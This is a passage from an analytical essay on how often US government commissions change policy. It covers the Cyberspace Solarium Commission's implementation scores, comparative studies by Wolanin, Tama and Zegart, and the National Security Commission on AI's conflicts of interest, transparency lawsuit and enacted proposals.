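The defence bill suited some subjects much better than others. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) describes at least seven of the fourteen military recommendations as implemented, six of them through defence bills. Congress has not passed the national privacy law the commission wanted or a national law on reporting data breaches to consumers, created a bureau of cyber statistics, or merged its own cybersecurity committees. These proposals belonged largely to committees other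 than those that write the defence bill, and several would have cost companies money or reduced committee chairs' power.

### One list, three success rates

When the commission closed, its former members and staff set up CSC 2.0, a nonprofit project at FDD, to promote and track its recommendations. Former members of the 9/11 Commission had similarly published "report cards" on the government's progress. CSC 2.0 also had a mandate, because the 2021 defence bill had called for annual reviews of implementation.

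Each assessment sorts the recommendations into five groups. The highest is for those on which the government has passed a law, issued an order or taken other definitive action. A recommendation is "nearing implementation" if the government has partly carried it out or if it is in a bill or order with a clear path to approval. It is "on track" if officials are considering it or there are reported signs of progress. The two lowest groups are for recommendations that have stalled.

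CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments* lists five reviews, from August 2021 to October 2025. The table shows the percentages in Ma and Montgomery's chart as numbers of recommendations, out of 82, and adds the groups together.

| Assessment | Fully implemented | Including those nearing implementation | Including those on track as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 18 (22%) | 29 (35%) | 65 (79%) |
| September 2022 | 25 (30%) | 48 (59%) | 70 (85%) |
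| September 2023 | 33 (40%) | 56 (68%) | 74 (90%) |
| September 2024 | 39 (48%) | 65 (79%) | 75 (91%) |
| October 2025 | 29 (35%) | 57 (70%) | 71 (87%) |

In 2025 the commission's success rate was 35, 70 or 87 percent, depending on the definition. (Adding Ma and Montgomery's rounded percentages gives 69 and 86 for the two broader rates.) The broadest definition is too generous to be very useful, because it already gave a rate of 79 percent in August 2021, when the government had finished only 18 of the 82 items.

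The definition of implementation also affects how serious the reversal looks. The number of fully implemented recommendations fell by ten, so at least ten lost that status, slightly more than a quarter of the 2024 total. But most of the downgraded items moved into the next groups, which the broader definitions still count. The total fell by 12 percent if it includes items nearing implementation, and by only 5 percent if it also includes items on track. The two middle groups grew, although CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* said that the percentages had dropped in every category.

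In March 2025, FDD's *SOLARIUM TURNS FIVE* (2025) said that Congress and the executive branch had "implemented 80 percent" of the original recommendations. Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* reported this as 80 percent "adopted". The figure evidently came from FDD's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024), which counted recommendations that were fully implemented or nearing implementation. The comparable figure for October 2025 is 70 percent. Comparing the 80 percent with the new 35 percent would wrongly suggest that more than half of the commission's achievements had been lost in seven months.

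Comparisons with other commissions have the same problem. FDD contrasts the Solarium's 58 percent adoption rate in its first years with Tama's finding that commissions without a crisis see about 31 percent of their recommendations fully adopted. But the 58 percent includes partial adoption. By September 2022 the government had fully implemented 30 percent of the Solarium's recommendations, about average for commissions without a crisis. The percentages therefore do not show that the Solarium did unusually well, though it may have, since it made so many recommendations and several of them created large new offices.

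### How completed reforms came undone

Ma and Montgomery mainly blame cuts and reorganisations under the second Trump administration. CISA lost nearly a third of its staff, the White House proposed reducing its budget by almost 17 percent, and the Department of Homeland Security let several of its contracts lapse. The defence bill could give CISA new powers, but the agency depends on separate spending bills for its money and on the administration for its staff.

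The State Department's bureau was reorganised despite having stronger legal protection. Officials cut its staff and split its work among other parts of the department. The bureau's first ambassador left on January 20, 2025, and the administration had not nominated a replacement by the time of the assessment. In the podcast interview *Grading the Trump Administration's Cybersecurity Efforts, with Rear Admiral (Ret.) Mark Montgomery* (Cedarbaum, Montgomery and Patja, 2025), Montgomery said that the reorganisation broke the law that established the bureau, and that one of the people planning it had never heard of that law. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had supported the law as a senator.

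The administration closed some other bodies outright. In March 2025 it abolished a council that had given companies legal cover to discuss threats with the government for nearly two decades, and some companies then shared less. In August the director of national intelligence announced that a centre that combined intelligence about cyberattacks would close. The commission had wanted Congress to strengthen it. The administration also cancelled more than $175 million in cyber-related foreign aid. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about attacks expired during the government shutdown that October because Congress did not renew it in time.

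Some reversals were deliberate policy changes. The administration ended federal work against foreign disinformation because it considered it censorship of Americans. A new government is entitled to abandon its predecessor's programmes, and a commission's approval does not make a programme right. The staff cuts are harder to defend as a policy change, since nobody argued that the country needed less protection from hackers. Montgomery recalled CISA's acting head saying that the agency had shrunk from 3,300 people to 2,200 with no appreciable loss of ability. Montgomery did not believe this, and said that in his decades of military command no subordinate had ever asked him to remove a third of the workforce.

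Montgomery acknowledged that a change of party always slows policy, normally by three to five months, while new officials wait for confirmation. The assessors stopped collecting evidence at the end of August, seven months into the new administration, so vacancies and late plans might explain some of the lower scores. A transition delay would not explain the closing of an office, however. Congress also resisted part of the programme. A House committee approved a 5 percent cut for CISA, and appropriators in both chambers rejected cuts to the federal agency that writes cybersecurity standards.

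Jiwon Ma, who wrote the assessment with Montgomery, thought the problem was older than the new administration. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* reports that she said the government was good at creating bodies such as the national cyber director's office but had not consistently considered what they needed as they grew.

CSC 2.0 has not published an assessment for 2026. Its 2025 assessment was the first to record a large loss. FDD had described it in March of that year as the "fifth and final" one, and the publication list on FDD's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* page, which runs to late November 2026, has no sixth. The project still produces reports, including one on protecting space systems, but nobody now publishes a yearly count of which recommendations survive.

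### Can a commission's successor grade its work?

Montgomery directed the commission and then helped grade it, and King signed the opening summary of the 2025 assessment. Both had an obvious interest in showing that the commission had succeeded. By 2025 they also had a reason to emphasise decline, since the assessment asked Congress and the administration to restore money and staff. These interests would bias the scores in opposite directions, so the net effect is hard to determine.

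The assessors' best defence is that they published a short explanation, usually with sources, for every recommendation, so a reader who distrusts a score can check it, much as critics of the 1970 pornography commission could check its technical studies. They also reported a result that made the commission's record look worse. Their detailed findings are more trustworthy than the headlines drawn from them. On October 9, 2025, thirteen days before the assessment came out, FDD still said that three-quarters of the recommendations "have been implemented". The assessment puts more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, in the top two groups, but its own chart shows 79, or 68 percent.

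The scoring has other weaknesses unrelated to anyone's motives. It gives the creation of the national cyber director the same weight as new cybersecurity professorships for the military. It also counts a recommendation as implemented whether or not the commission contributed to the change. For example, the commission wanted Congress to amend a law on company reporting, and it got credit when the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote disclosure rules instead. The commission's influence is much clearer where Congress enacted text that its staff had drafted.

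Ma and Montgomery do not seem to have followed their own definitions exactly. By those definitions, the State Department's bureau should still count as fully implemented because the law creating it remains in force, but they downgraded it because its money and staff were cut. Judging whether a reform still works is more useful than checking whether a law exists, but they were less strict elsewhere. For example, they still describe a recommendation on cyber exercises as implemented, although two administrations had proposed cutting the centre that helps run them.

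### Did compromise make the report too timid?

Officials who sit on a commission can weaken proposals that would inconvenience their departments. One of the Solarium's directors said that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind". Samantha Ravich, a commissioner, said that when members could not agree, they considered whether a divisive proposal was worth including if it risked minority views that critics could exploit. The public cannot know which proposals they left out. Some members' agencies also stood to gain from the report, which called for a stronger FBI role and a separate funding category for the military's cyber command. Montgomery called the commission "potentially not a completely legal commission" because of its mixed membership, though he did not explain the legal problem.

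Still, the officials left some bold proposals in the report. It proposed making companies legally liable for insecure products, which the software industry was unlikely to welcome, and having Congress give up its overlapping committees. Few of the boldest proposals made much progress. Compromise within the commission probably made the others easier to enact, but it also made the commission somewhat less independent.

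James Lewis made a more basic criticism in *Cyber Solarium and the Sunset of Cybersecurity*, a 2020 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He thought the strategy itself was wrong, because the catastrophic cyberattack predicted since the 1990s had never happened and attempts to deter ordinary attacks had routinely failed. In his view, deterrence left the initiative to the other side, and the commission had borrowed it from nuclear strategy, where it fitted much better. If he was right, a high score would mean only that the government had carried out a bad plan efficiently.

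Montgomery replies that layered deterrence includes far more than threats. It uses sanctions, negotiation and better defences as well as retaliation, and many of these measures would be worth having even if they deterred no one. Lewis accepted much of this. He wanted the government to create the State Department bureau immediately, and he supported strengthening CISA. Ma and Montgomery later concede that attacks continue, and conclude that adversaries do not face severe enough consequences. This evidence does not settle the argument about deterrence, because Lewis could take it as another failure while the commission's supporters could respond that the strategy was never fully tried.

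Lewis also advised against creating a national cyber director, predicting that the director would end up in a satellite office, struggling for influence. He was partly right. The director can review agencies' cybersecurity budgets but cannot make them change their spending, and Nextgov reports past tensions with the National Security Council's cyber staff. But the office has lasted, and it had 85 people in 2025. Sean Cairncross, its third Senate-confirmed director, was still warning about AI and old security flaws in September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). In December, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders urged the Senate to confirm Kirsten Davies as the next director (Starks, 2026, *Former cyber chiefs and CISOs rally behind Kirsten Davies ahead of confirmation*).

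## How often commissions change policy

Like the Solarium's assessors, researchers who compare many commissions get success rates that depend heavily on what they count. Their results range from 10 percent to more than 80 percent. The highest figure is the share of certain commissions whose reports led to at least some legislation. The lowest is the success rate for individual recommendations, most of which came from think tanks and government staff rather than commissions.

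### Presidential commissions from Truman to Ford

The first systematic study, published by Thomas Wolanin in 1975, traced the government's response to 99 presidential commissions, from the start of Harry Truman's presidency in 1945 to the end of Richard Nixon's first term in 1973. *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission* (Moore 1985), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, used his results to argue for a commission on welfare and pension spending. It cites page 138 of Wolanin's book for the claim that over two-thirds of the commissions appointed between 1948 and 1973 had at least one principal recommendation adopted.

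Hagenstein (1977), in *Commissions and Public Land Policies*, summarised the same part of the book differently. He reported that the president supported a major recommendation from 68 percent of the commissions, through a message, a bill or administrative action, but that the government carried out major recommendations from only 58 percent. Moore therefore seems to have mistaken the figure for presidential support, "over two-thirds", for the rate of adoption. Tama puts Wolanin's result lower still, at "roughly half".

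Moore also claimed that when a president proposed measures based on a commission's advice, Congress enacted them over 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for all domestic presidential initiatives. The 80 percent figure comes from a 1979 book by Tutchings, who studied more than 100 commissions. Moore's table covers only the 51 whose recommendations a president had supported. Some legislation followed in over 80 percent of those cases, and the government took no action in 12 percent.

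The figures in the two books are fairly close. If presidents supported 68 percent of commissions and the government acted on 88 percent of those, then about 60 percent of all commissions got some action, compared with Wolanin's 58 percent.

The comparison with 46 percent is much weaker because Moore compared a share of commissions with a share of proposals. Suppose a president sends Congress three bills based on one report, and each has the usual 46 percent chance of passing, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54, or about 16 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 84 percent. Commissions could therefore reach Moore's figure without improving any bill's chances.

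Presidents also choose which proposals to support. A president who expects Congress to reject a proposal can decline to send it to Congress, and the commission's report then drops out of the sample. Some of the high success rate may therefore reflect how well presidents predict what will pass.

### Tama's study of national security commissions

*The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011) avoids that problem by covering all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006, whether or not the president liked their advice. Tama left out the base-closure commissions because they had more than advisory power.

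He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and other officials. Besides applying his two-year test of adoption, he averaged their ratings of each commission's impact on a scale of one to five. The 9/11 Commission had the highest average, 4.61, according to Holsti and colleagues. A 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33. The median was 2.95, just below the middle of the scale, which is respectable given commissions' reputation for being useless.

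Tama then tested which kinds of commission had the most influence, using statistical methods that account for several differences between commissions at once. Commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. He argues that their influence depends more on political credibility than on specialised knowledge.

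How often commissions change policy depends most on whether they are crisis commissions or agenda commissions. *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (Tama, 2011) concludes that the usual cynicism about commissions is justified for agenda commissions but not for crisis commissions. The 31 percent adoption rate that the Solarium's supporters quoted was Tama's figure for agenda commissions. Tama finds the difference ironic because politicians often appoint crisis commissions to deflect pressure and agenda commissions to change policy.

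The commission that President George W. Bush created in 2004 to examine the intelligence on Iraqi weapons changed policy, although few people expected much from a panel he had appointed for political reasons. Its 74 proposals included a new national security service inside the FBI and a national security division in the Justice Department. The FBI's director opposed the first, and Justice Department officials disagreed about the second. The White House pressed the agencies to act, and both bodies existed within a year or so. A senior FBI official told Tama that the bureau had opposed the reorganisation and that it happened because the commission had prompted Bush to push for it. This testimony is unusually strong because the official had no obvious reason to flatter the commission.

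Commissions are more likely to change policy after a disaster, but CONTU and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission both did so without one.

### Commissions as focal points

Tama's explanation starts from the idea of a focal point in bargaining theory. If two friends agree to meet in a strange city but forget to say where, both may go to the main railway station. The station is a focal point because each friend goes where the other is most likely to think of going, even if somewhere else would be better.

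Legislators can have a similar problem after a disaster. Most want to act, but they have many competing plans, and each party may prefer no law to the other's version. A unanimous report from respected Republicans and Democrats makes one plan stand out. A legislator can support it without appearing to surrender to the other side, and can expect colleagues to do the same. Without a crisis, most legislators are content to do nothing, so a focal point is of little use.

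This account also helps explain why a narrow mandate and a quick start are useful. A narrow subject gives commissioners less to disagree about and requires action from fewer officials, while a panel that starts quickly can report before the pressure fades. Presidential panels start sooner than congressional ones and tend to be less polarised. Yet by Tama's count, Congress created 29 of the 45 national security commissions formed between 1993 and 2011. He thinks centrist legislators frustrated with Congress were behind many of these.

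According to *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (Tama), a president can also use a commission's credibility against the government's own agencies, as Bush did with the FBI.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the two inquiries into the September 11 attacks. The House and Senate intelligence committees, which investigated first, found serious failures, but their members split along party lines over who was to blame and could not agree on remedies, as Tama recalls in Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, none of them then in office. When Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Jamie Gorelick, one of the Democrats, for failed counterterrorism policies, her Republican colleagues were among her strongest defenders.

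The 9/11 Commission's unanimous report, published in July 2004, proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre. President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes, but Congress enacted them that year.

Both inquiries followed the same attacks, so the crisis alone can't explain why only one succeeded. But the commission had other advantages. It could build on the committees' work, its report became a bestseller in an election year, and its members kept lobbying afterwards. One of them, Lee Hamilton, had publicly supported creating a director of national intelligence before the commission began. Tama accepts that most commission proposals are not new, and says commissions often lend existing ideas "a veneer of bipartisan credibility".

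The 9/11 Commission is also an exception to two of Tama's three main findings, since Congress created it and its mandate was broad. He replies that the conditions of a commission's creation do not determine its impact, and that much depends on how the members do the job. That is reasonable, but the exception is a little awkward because this was the most successful commission in his sample.

It is less clear whom a commission's credibility persuades. Tama thinks strong public support overcame the opposition to the 2004 law, whereas Miller and Reeves found that crediting a policy to a commission did not make people like it more. Both could be right, because the 9/11 Commission had many months of publicity, while the people in the experiments read only a paragraph. But if a commission's name does little by itself to win public support, the commission probably serves as a focal point mainly for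 legislators, who need to know what their colleagues will accept.

### Does unanimity help?

Tama summarised his findings in a 2021 Just Security article, *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*. About two-thirds of the commissions he had studied reported unanimously, and the government adopted about half of the most important recommendations from those commissions. For commissions with dissents, it adopted about a third. If each commission counts equally, these figures imply an overall rate of about 44 percent.

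Unanimity probably helps a commission get its proposals adopted, because opponents like to quote dissenters, as Chief Justice Burger did with the 1970 pornography commission. But the figures cannot show how much it helps, because proposals that offend nobody are easier both for commissioners to agree on and for the government to adopt.

Commissioners can also reach agreement by recommending less. Hagenstein, a former senior staff member of a commission on public lands, thought that consensus often required "fuzzy recommendations supported by generalities". Tama concedes that getting bland advice adopted is no great achievement. A commissioner who drops a bold proposal to secure unanimity may raise the commission's success rate but reduce its effect.

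Tama found no clear evidence that commissions do better with fewer recommendations. He thinks highlighting a few matters more, since journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful. William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, said one commission lacked influence because it had no "one big recommendation to get people's attention".

### Zegart and the reports before September 11

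*Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) reached a much gloomier conclusion. It examined twelve unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and September 2001. The studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence. Before the September 11 attacks, the government had fully implemented 35 of the 340 (10 percent), partly implemented another 30, and taken no action on 268 (79 percent).

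The studies largely agreed with one another. In *9/11*, a blog post about her book, Zegart (2007) writes that about 84 percent of the intelligence recommendations dealt with four problems: agencies did not share information, did not work together, set priorities badly and had too few good human sources. She also writes there that most of the 35 successes were suggestions to study a problem further, though in the book she says only that several were.

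Zegart asked at least two people about each recommendation, choosing people who were likely to overstate progress. When they disagreed, she recorded the more favourable answer. The true rate of full implementation may therefore have been below 10 percent.

But the 79 percent figure is not a failure rate for commissions, because only six of the twelve studies came from blue-ribbon commissions. The others came from think tanks, a congressional staff, the FBI and a White House programme to improve government. Adding up the figures in her table shows that these six made only 97 of the 340 intelligence recommendations. Five of the six also reported in 1999 or later, so the government had less than three years to act on their advice before the attacks, and in one case about eight months.

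Tama gives two reasons why his results differ from Zegart's. First, she counted a recommendation only if the government implemented it, while he counted any that the government adopted. Second, she studied the 1990s, when most intelligence commissions had no major crisis to help them, while his sample also includes the years after September 11. Her findings from the 1990s don't contradict his theory, which predicts that most of the reports she studied would fail.

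He also argues that a shelved report can be useful later, and his main example is the Hart-Rudman Commission. President Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing on its recommendations in 2001. After the September 11 attacks, journalists rediscovered its report, and Congress then used its main proposal to create a homeland security department, which combined 22 organisations with about 180,000 employees. Zegart's main count would probably have missed this even if it had continued past September 2001, because only six of the commission's fifty recommendations concerned intelligence.

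The Hart-Rudman case shows that an ignored proposal can shape a law once circumstances change, but we can't infer from it how often this happens. People remember the report that Congress eventually used, not the ones it still ignores. Nobody can prove that a neglected report has failed for good, because it might still be used later. A researcher could estimate how often neglected proposals succeed by choosing a group of them in advance and checking after ten and twenty years whether any had shaped a law.

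Some critics questioned whether the government should have followed the advice. *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, a commentary on an article by Zegart, objects that she assumed the agencies needed reorganising. In the critics' view, the agencies had given accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat. If the critics are right, ignoring some of the 268 recommendations may have been sensible. Zegart herself wrote in a later article that some of the changes made after 2001 had failed and that others had produced more red tape than results.

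### What the counts can and cannot measure

| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanin, as reported by Hagenstein | 99 presidential commissions, 1945–1973 | Government carried out major recommendations | 58% of commissions |
| Tutchings, as reported by Moore | 51 commissions that presidents supported, Truman to Ford | Some legislation followed | Over 80% of commissions |
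| Tama | National security commissions since 1981 | Government adopted a main recommendation | About half if the report was unanimous, a third if not |
| Zegart | 340 intelligence recommendations from twelve studies, 1991–2001 | Government fully implemented the recommendation | 10% of recommendations |

Wolanin's and Tutchings's figures are a poor measure of how much of a report the government accepted. A commission that got one of its 200 proposals enacted could count the same as one that got everything it asked for. Zegart's figure gives a minor change in training the same weight as a new agency. Tama focuses on the main recommendations, which is the best compromise, though someone has to decide which those are.

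A commission under Admiral William Crowe examined the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, and the government then spent more on embassy security. Tama counts this as a success. Erik Dahl points out that neither the bombings nor the commission changed how Americans saw the terrorist threat, and the September 11 attacks came three years later. It would be unfair to blame Crowe's panel for those attacks, but the case shows that a commission can be rated a success without changing how the country sees the threat.

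Tama's ratings are less reliable than his adoption figures. Many of the people he interviewed had worked on the commissions they were rating, and they may have wanted to believe their time was well spent. He also interviewed the officials responsible for each subject, partly because they would know about quiet changes inside agencies. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013) reports a 79 percent response rate for a later version of the data, which runs to January 2009, so refusals are probably not a serious problem.

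The small number of raters is a bigger problem. Tama had between two and twenty interviews per commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, who worked for a 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies, was annoyed that it scored 2.78, below the 3.08 of a 2000 commission on terrorism. The government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals in the following year and a half. Johnson credits his own commission with less visible changes, such as consolidating satellite surveillance and publishing the total intelligence budget. He is hardly neutral, but he has a point about the scores. If only two people rate a commission and one of them changes a score by one point, the average moves by 0.5, more than the gap between those two commissions. The ratings are precise enough to separate the 9/11 Commission from a failure, but not to rank middling commissions.

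Adopted proposals can be counted only if someone keeps records of them. In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Better Followup System Needed To Deal With Recommendations By Study Commissions* on what had happened to a public lands report with 137 recommendations. After five years, it was difficult to tell how many of them the government had carried out. The Interior Department had claimed that a single bill related to over 100 of the recommendations, but did not explain how. The auditors found much better follow-up for a commission on government purchasing, whose proposals both Congress and the executive branch were tracking.

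A count of adopted proposals misses some kinds of influence, such as helping to prevent a bad law. Moore, relying partly on Wolanin, credits President Johnson's automation commission with reducing the demand for laws against automation. By 1968 the main American union federation accepted that technological change was usually desirable. But falling unemployment explains these changes at least as well, and it is very hard to show why a law was not passed.

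Counting only the policy changes made within a set time after a report can also miss a commission's influence. Moore traces the civil rights laws of the 1960s to a committee that Truman appointed nearly twenty years earlier. A longer time limit would include this case and the Warnock Committee's, but it would also credit commissions with changes that other people brought about in the meantime.

Tama's results may not apply to domestic policy, because he studied only national security. Most people notice a change in their taxes or pensions far more than a reorganisation of the intelligence agencies. President Obama's commission on the national debt proposed spending cuts and tax increases, and only 11 of its 18 members supported the final report. Twelve of the members were serving in Congress and faced the usual party pressures. Tama also lists the Kerner Commission and President Bush's commission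 on Social Security among the failures. He expects domestic commissions to have considerable influence after a crisis too, but he cannot test this with his data. Wolanin's 58 percent is no help either, because he used a different measure and studied a less polarised period.

All four counts are American. Hagenstein thought that English royal commissions had "a remarkable record of achievement", perhaps because the Crown's role separated them from the government of the day, but he gave no figures. Commissions in parliamentary countries could well do better than American ones, since a government with a majority can usually pass the laws it wants. But such a government can also leave a report unimplemented for ten years, as happened with Canada's royal commission on reproductive technology.

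## Commissions on artificial intelligence since 2018

Commissions on artificial intelligence (AI) are too recent to appear in any of these counts. Three have finished their work, and legislation followed each. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021, an expert group advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020, and a small working group advised the governor of California in 2024 and 2025. All three had to find experts in a field where many worked for, or invested in, the companies their advice would affect.

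### The companies on the national security commission

Congress created the fifteen-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense act of August 2018. Leaders of six congressional committees nominated twelve members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce nominated the other three, according to the commission's member list. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, became chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman.

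Four other members were senior people at large technology companies: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories. All four companies wanted to sell computing services to the Pentagon, which in December 2022 chose them to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Those contracts did not come from the commission's report, but they suggest how much the companies had at stake in federal purchasing.

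The mandate also favored AI development, since Congress asked for the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. Ethics was among the commission's nine subjects, but a panel asked how to advance AI was unlikely to conclude that the government should use less of it.

Schmidt's own interests attracted the most criticism. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists his investments, which included an early stake in Rebellion Defense, a company that builds AI for the military. His financial disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of his colleagues, but its length is not evidence of misconduct, since a billionaire will have many investments. The government withheld the entire form from people who asked to see it, so outsiders could not check which recommendations might make him money.

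The commissioners made some allowance for conflicts of interest when they approved the final report on March 1, 2021. Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2 covered the Pentagon's digital infrastructure, and chapter 11 covered federal research spending and a national network of computing resources for researchers. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Catz or Jassy, although Oracle and Amazon sold cloud computing too.

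Abstaining from a vote is a weak safeguard because a member can influence a chapter long before the vote, and these members had discussed the subject together for two years. The chapters were also hard to separate. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that the report's recommendations were "interlocking and mutually reinforcing". If so, a commissioner with an interest in chapter 11 also had an interest in the chapters that depended on it.

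The report contains mixed evidence of bias. It recommended far more public spending on AI, which would help the companies, and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. But it also warned that a few companies' dominance of the AI industry was stifling competition, a warning that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had no commercial reason to want. Many security officials with no commercial stake in AI shared the commission's alarm about China. The companies' presence probably affected the report's omissions more than its recommendations.

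The commission did not propose any binding limits on how the government could use AI, which was its main omission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had urged it to do so. Winters, who worked for EPIC, wrote that the commission had paid "lip service" to privacy and made no specific recommendations to protect individuals. This is too harsh, because according to EPIC's own summary, the report proposed mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. The commissioners were willing to have the government study and report on its AI, but they left others to decide what to prohibit.

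### The lawsuit that opened the meetings

The commission met in private for its first year. Between March 2019 and January 2020, it held five full meetings and dozens of working group sessions, and heard more than 100 briefings. It announced none of the meetings in advance. EPIC requested the records and access to the meetings, and sued in September 2019 after the commission did not comply.

The dispute concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to meet in public. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency and had to release its records. The commission then argued that it could not be both an agency and an advisory committee, but McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020. He saw no conflict between producing old records under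 the first law and keeping the public informed in the future under the second.

The commission held public meetings from then on. It had begun releasing records in January 2020, including an internal report that condemned China's surveillance as draconian but also described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI. EPIC chose which documents to highlight, and the report was written for the commissioners and does not necessarily represent their views. Without the lawsuit, however, outsiders would not have known what the commissioners were reading.

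The ruling came after the commission had published its first set of detailed recommendations in March 2020, while its meetings were still closed. In March 2021, Schmidt and three colleagues told Congress that for two years they had "operated in a transparent manner". They had done so for only about the last nine months, because a court had ordered it.

### How many recommendations became law?

The 756-page final report had sixteen chapters, with a set of "blueprints" that included draft bills and executive orders. *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, a press release printed by Datanami (2021), describes the vote as unanimous, which is accurate only if the two abstentions do not count as dissent. Like the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the AI commission relied mainly on the annual defence bill to get its proposals enacted.

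Accounts of the National Security Commission on AI's success differ by a factor of ten. Leishman (2024) reports in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October* that, by the commission's own count, the defence act for fiscal year 2021 included "over 19" of its recommendations. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the newsletter The Batch summarising a Wired article, says that the commission's recommendations entered more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. It also quotes Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, as giving the figure of 19 for the defence act.

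The larger number, 190, cannot be a count of laws. The National Archives' *117th Congress* lists only 81 public laws for the entire 2021 session. In September 2021 the commission claimed on Twitter to have inspired "hundreds of bills--some already law". The figure of 190 most likely began as a count of bills or individual provisions that somebody later mistook for laws. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so even 190 bills would be evidence that legislators paid attention to the commission's work rather than adopted its proposals.

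The smaller number, 19, is credible, but dividing it by the number of recommendations in the final report doesn't give a meaningful success rate. With Honor, a group that lobbied for some of the commission's proposals, counts 45 recommendations in that report. But the defence act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the report came out, so the 19 must have come from earlier reports.

The act did contain some substantial measures. It made the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary of defense and let the director buy up to $75 million of AI systems a year, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2021). (MeriTalk mistakenly says the director would report to the secretary.) The act also created a White House office to coordinate AI policy, required the National Institute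 of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risk, and addressed the idea of a shared national computing resource for researchers.

The commission does not deserve sole credit for all of this. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* says that Stanford's own AI institute had "a leading role" in shaping the provision on shared computing. Rigler also credited the AI commission with prompting the State Department to create a cyberspace bureau, but the Solarium Commission had recommended one too. If both commissions count the bureau as a success, adding their totals will count it twice.

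In the next defence act, passed in December 2021, Congress gave the secretary of defense a limited duty to respond to the commission's recommendations. Under the provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, the secretary had to tell the congressional defence committees for two years whether the department intended to act on each recommendation, when and with what funding, and had to justify any refusal. Section 247 covered only the Pentagon and, unlike the National Research Act of 1974, did not require the answers to be public. It took effect after the commission had closed, so no commissioner had an official role in judging the answers.

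### What survives of its proposals

The commission's best-known number, $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026, did not become policy. The commission wanted Congress to reach it by doubling spending every year, starting from $2 billion in 2022. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for 2022, not far below the proposed path, but doubling four times in a row is very hard when Congress negotiates spending every year. In the autumn of 2023 the commission's former executive director, Yll Bajraktari, was still asking senators for the $32 billion in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, published the following May, endorsed the figure as a goal to reach "as soon as possible".

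Bajraktari was also still asking for a technology council led by the vice president, which the commission had considered central to its strategy. Congress enacted a digital service academy for the Defense Department, but as a scholarship programme rather than the accredited university the commission had imagined. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its risk framework in January 2023, and companies and agencies have used it widely. Congress also passed large subsidies for chip factories in 2022, broadly as the commission wanted, although a global chip shortage had given legislators a separate reason to act.

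The Pentagon's AI office shows how an enacted reform can be partly reversed without being abolished. In 2022 the department folded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office under a chief digital and AI officer, who also reported to the deputy secretary. On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary moved the office under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". The move ended the direct line to the deputy secretary a little over four and a half years after the act that required it.

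It is less clear whether the move did any damage. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the centre, said it signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. The department said the move would bring research and use closer together. In May 2026 the office was still under research and engineering. Its acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now move "much more quickly", though an official in his position would be expected to say so. Still, the commission's aim was for the military to adopt AI faster, and the office's place in the hierarchy was only a means to that. Congress could restore the old arrangement, as it did in 2023 for another Pentagon technology unit.

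### Schmidt's successor body

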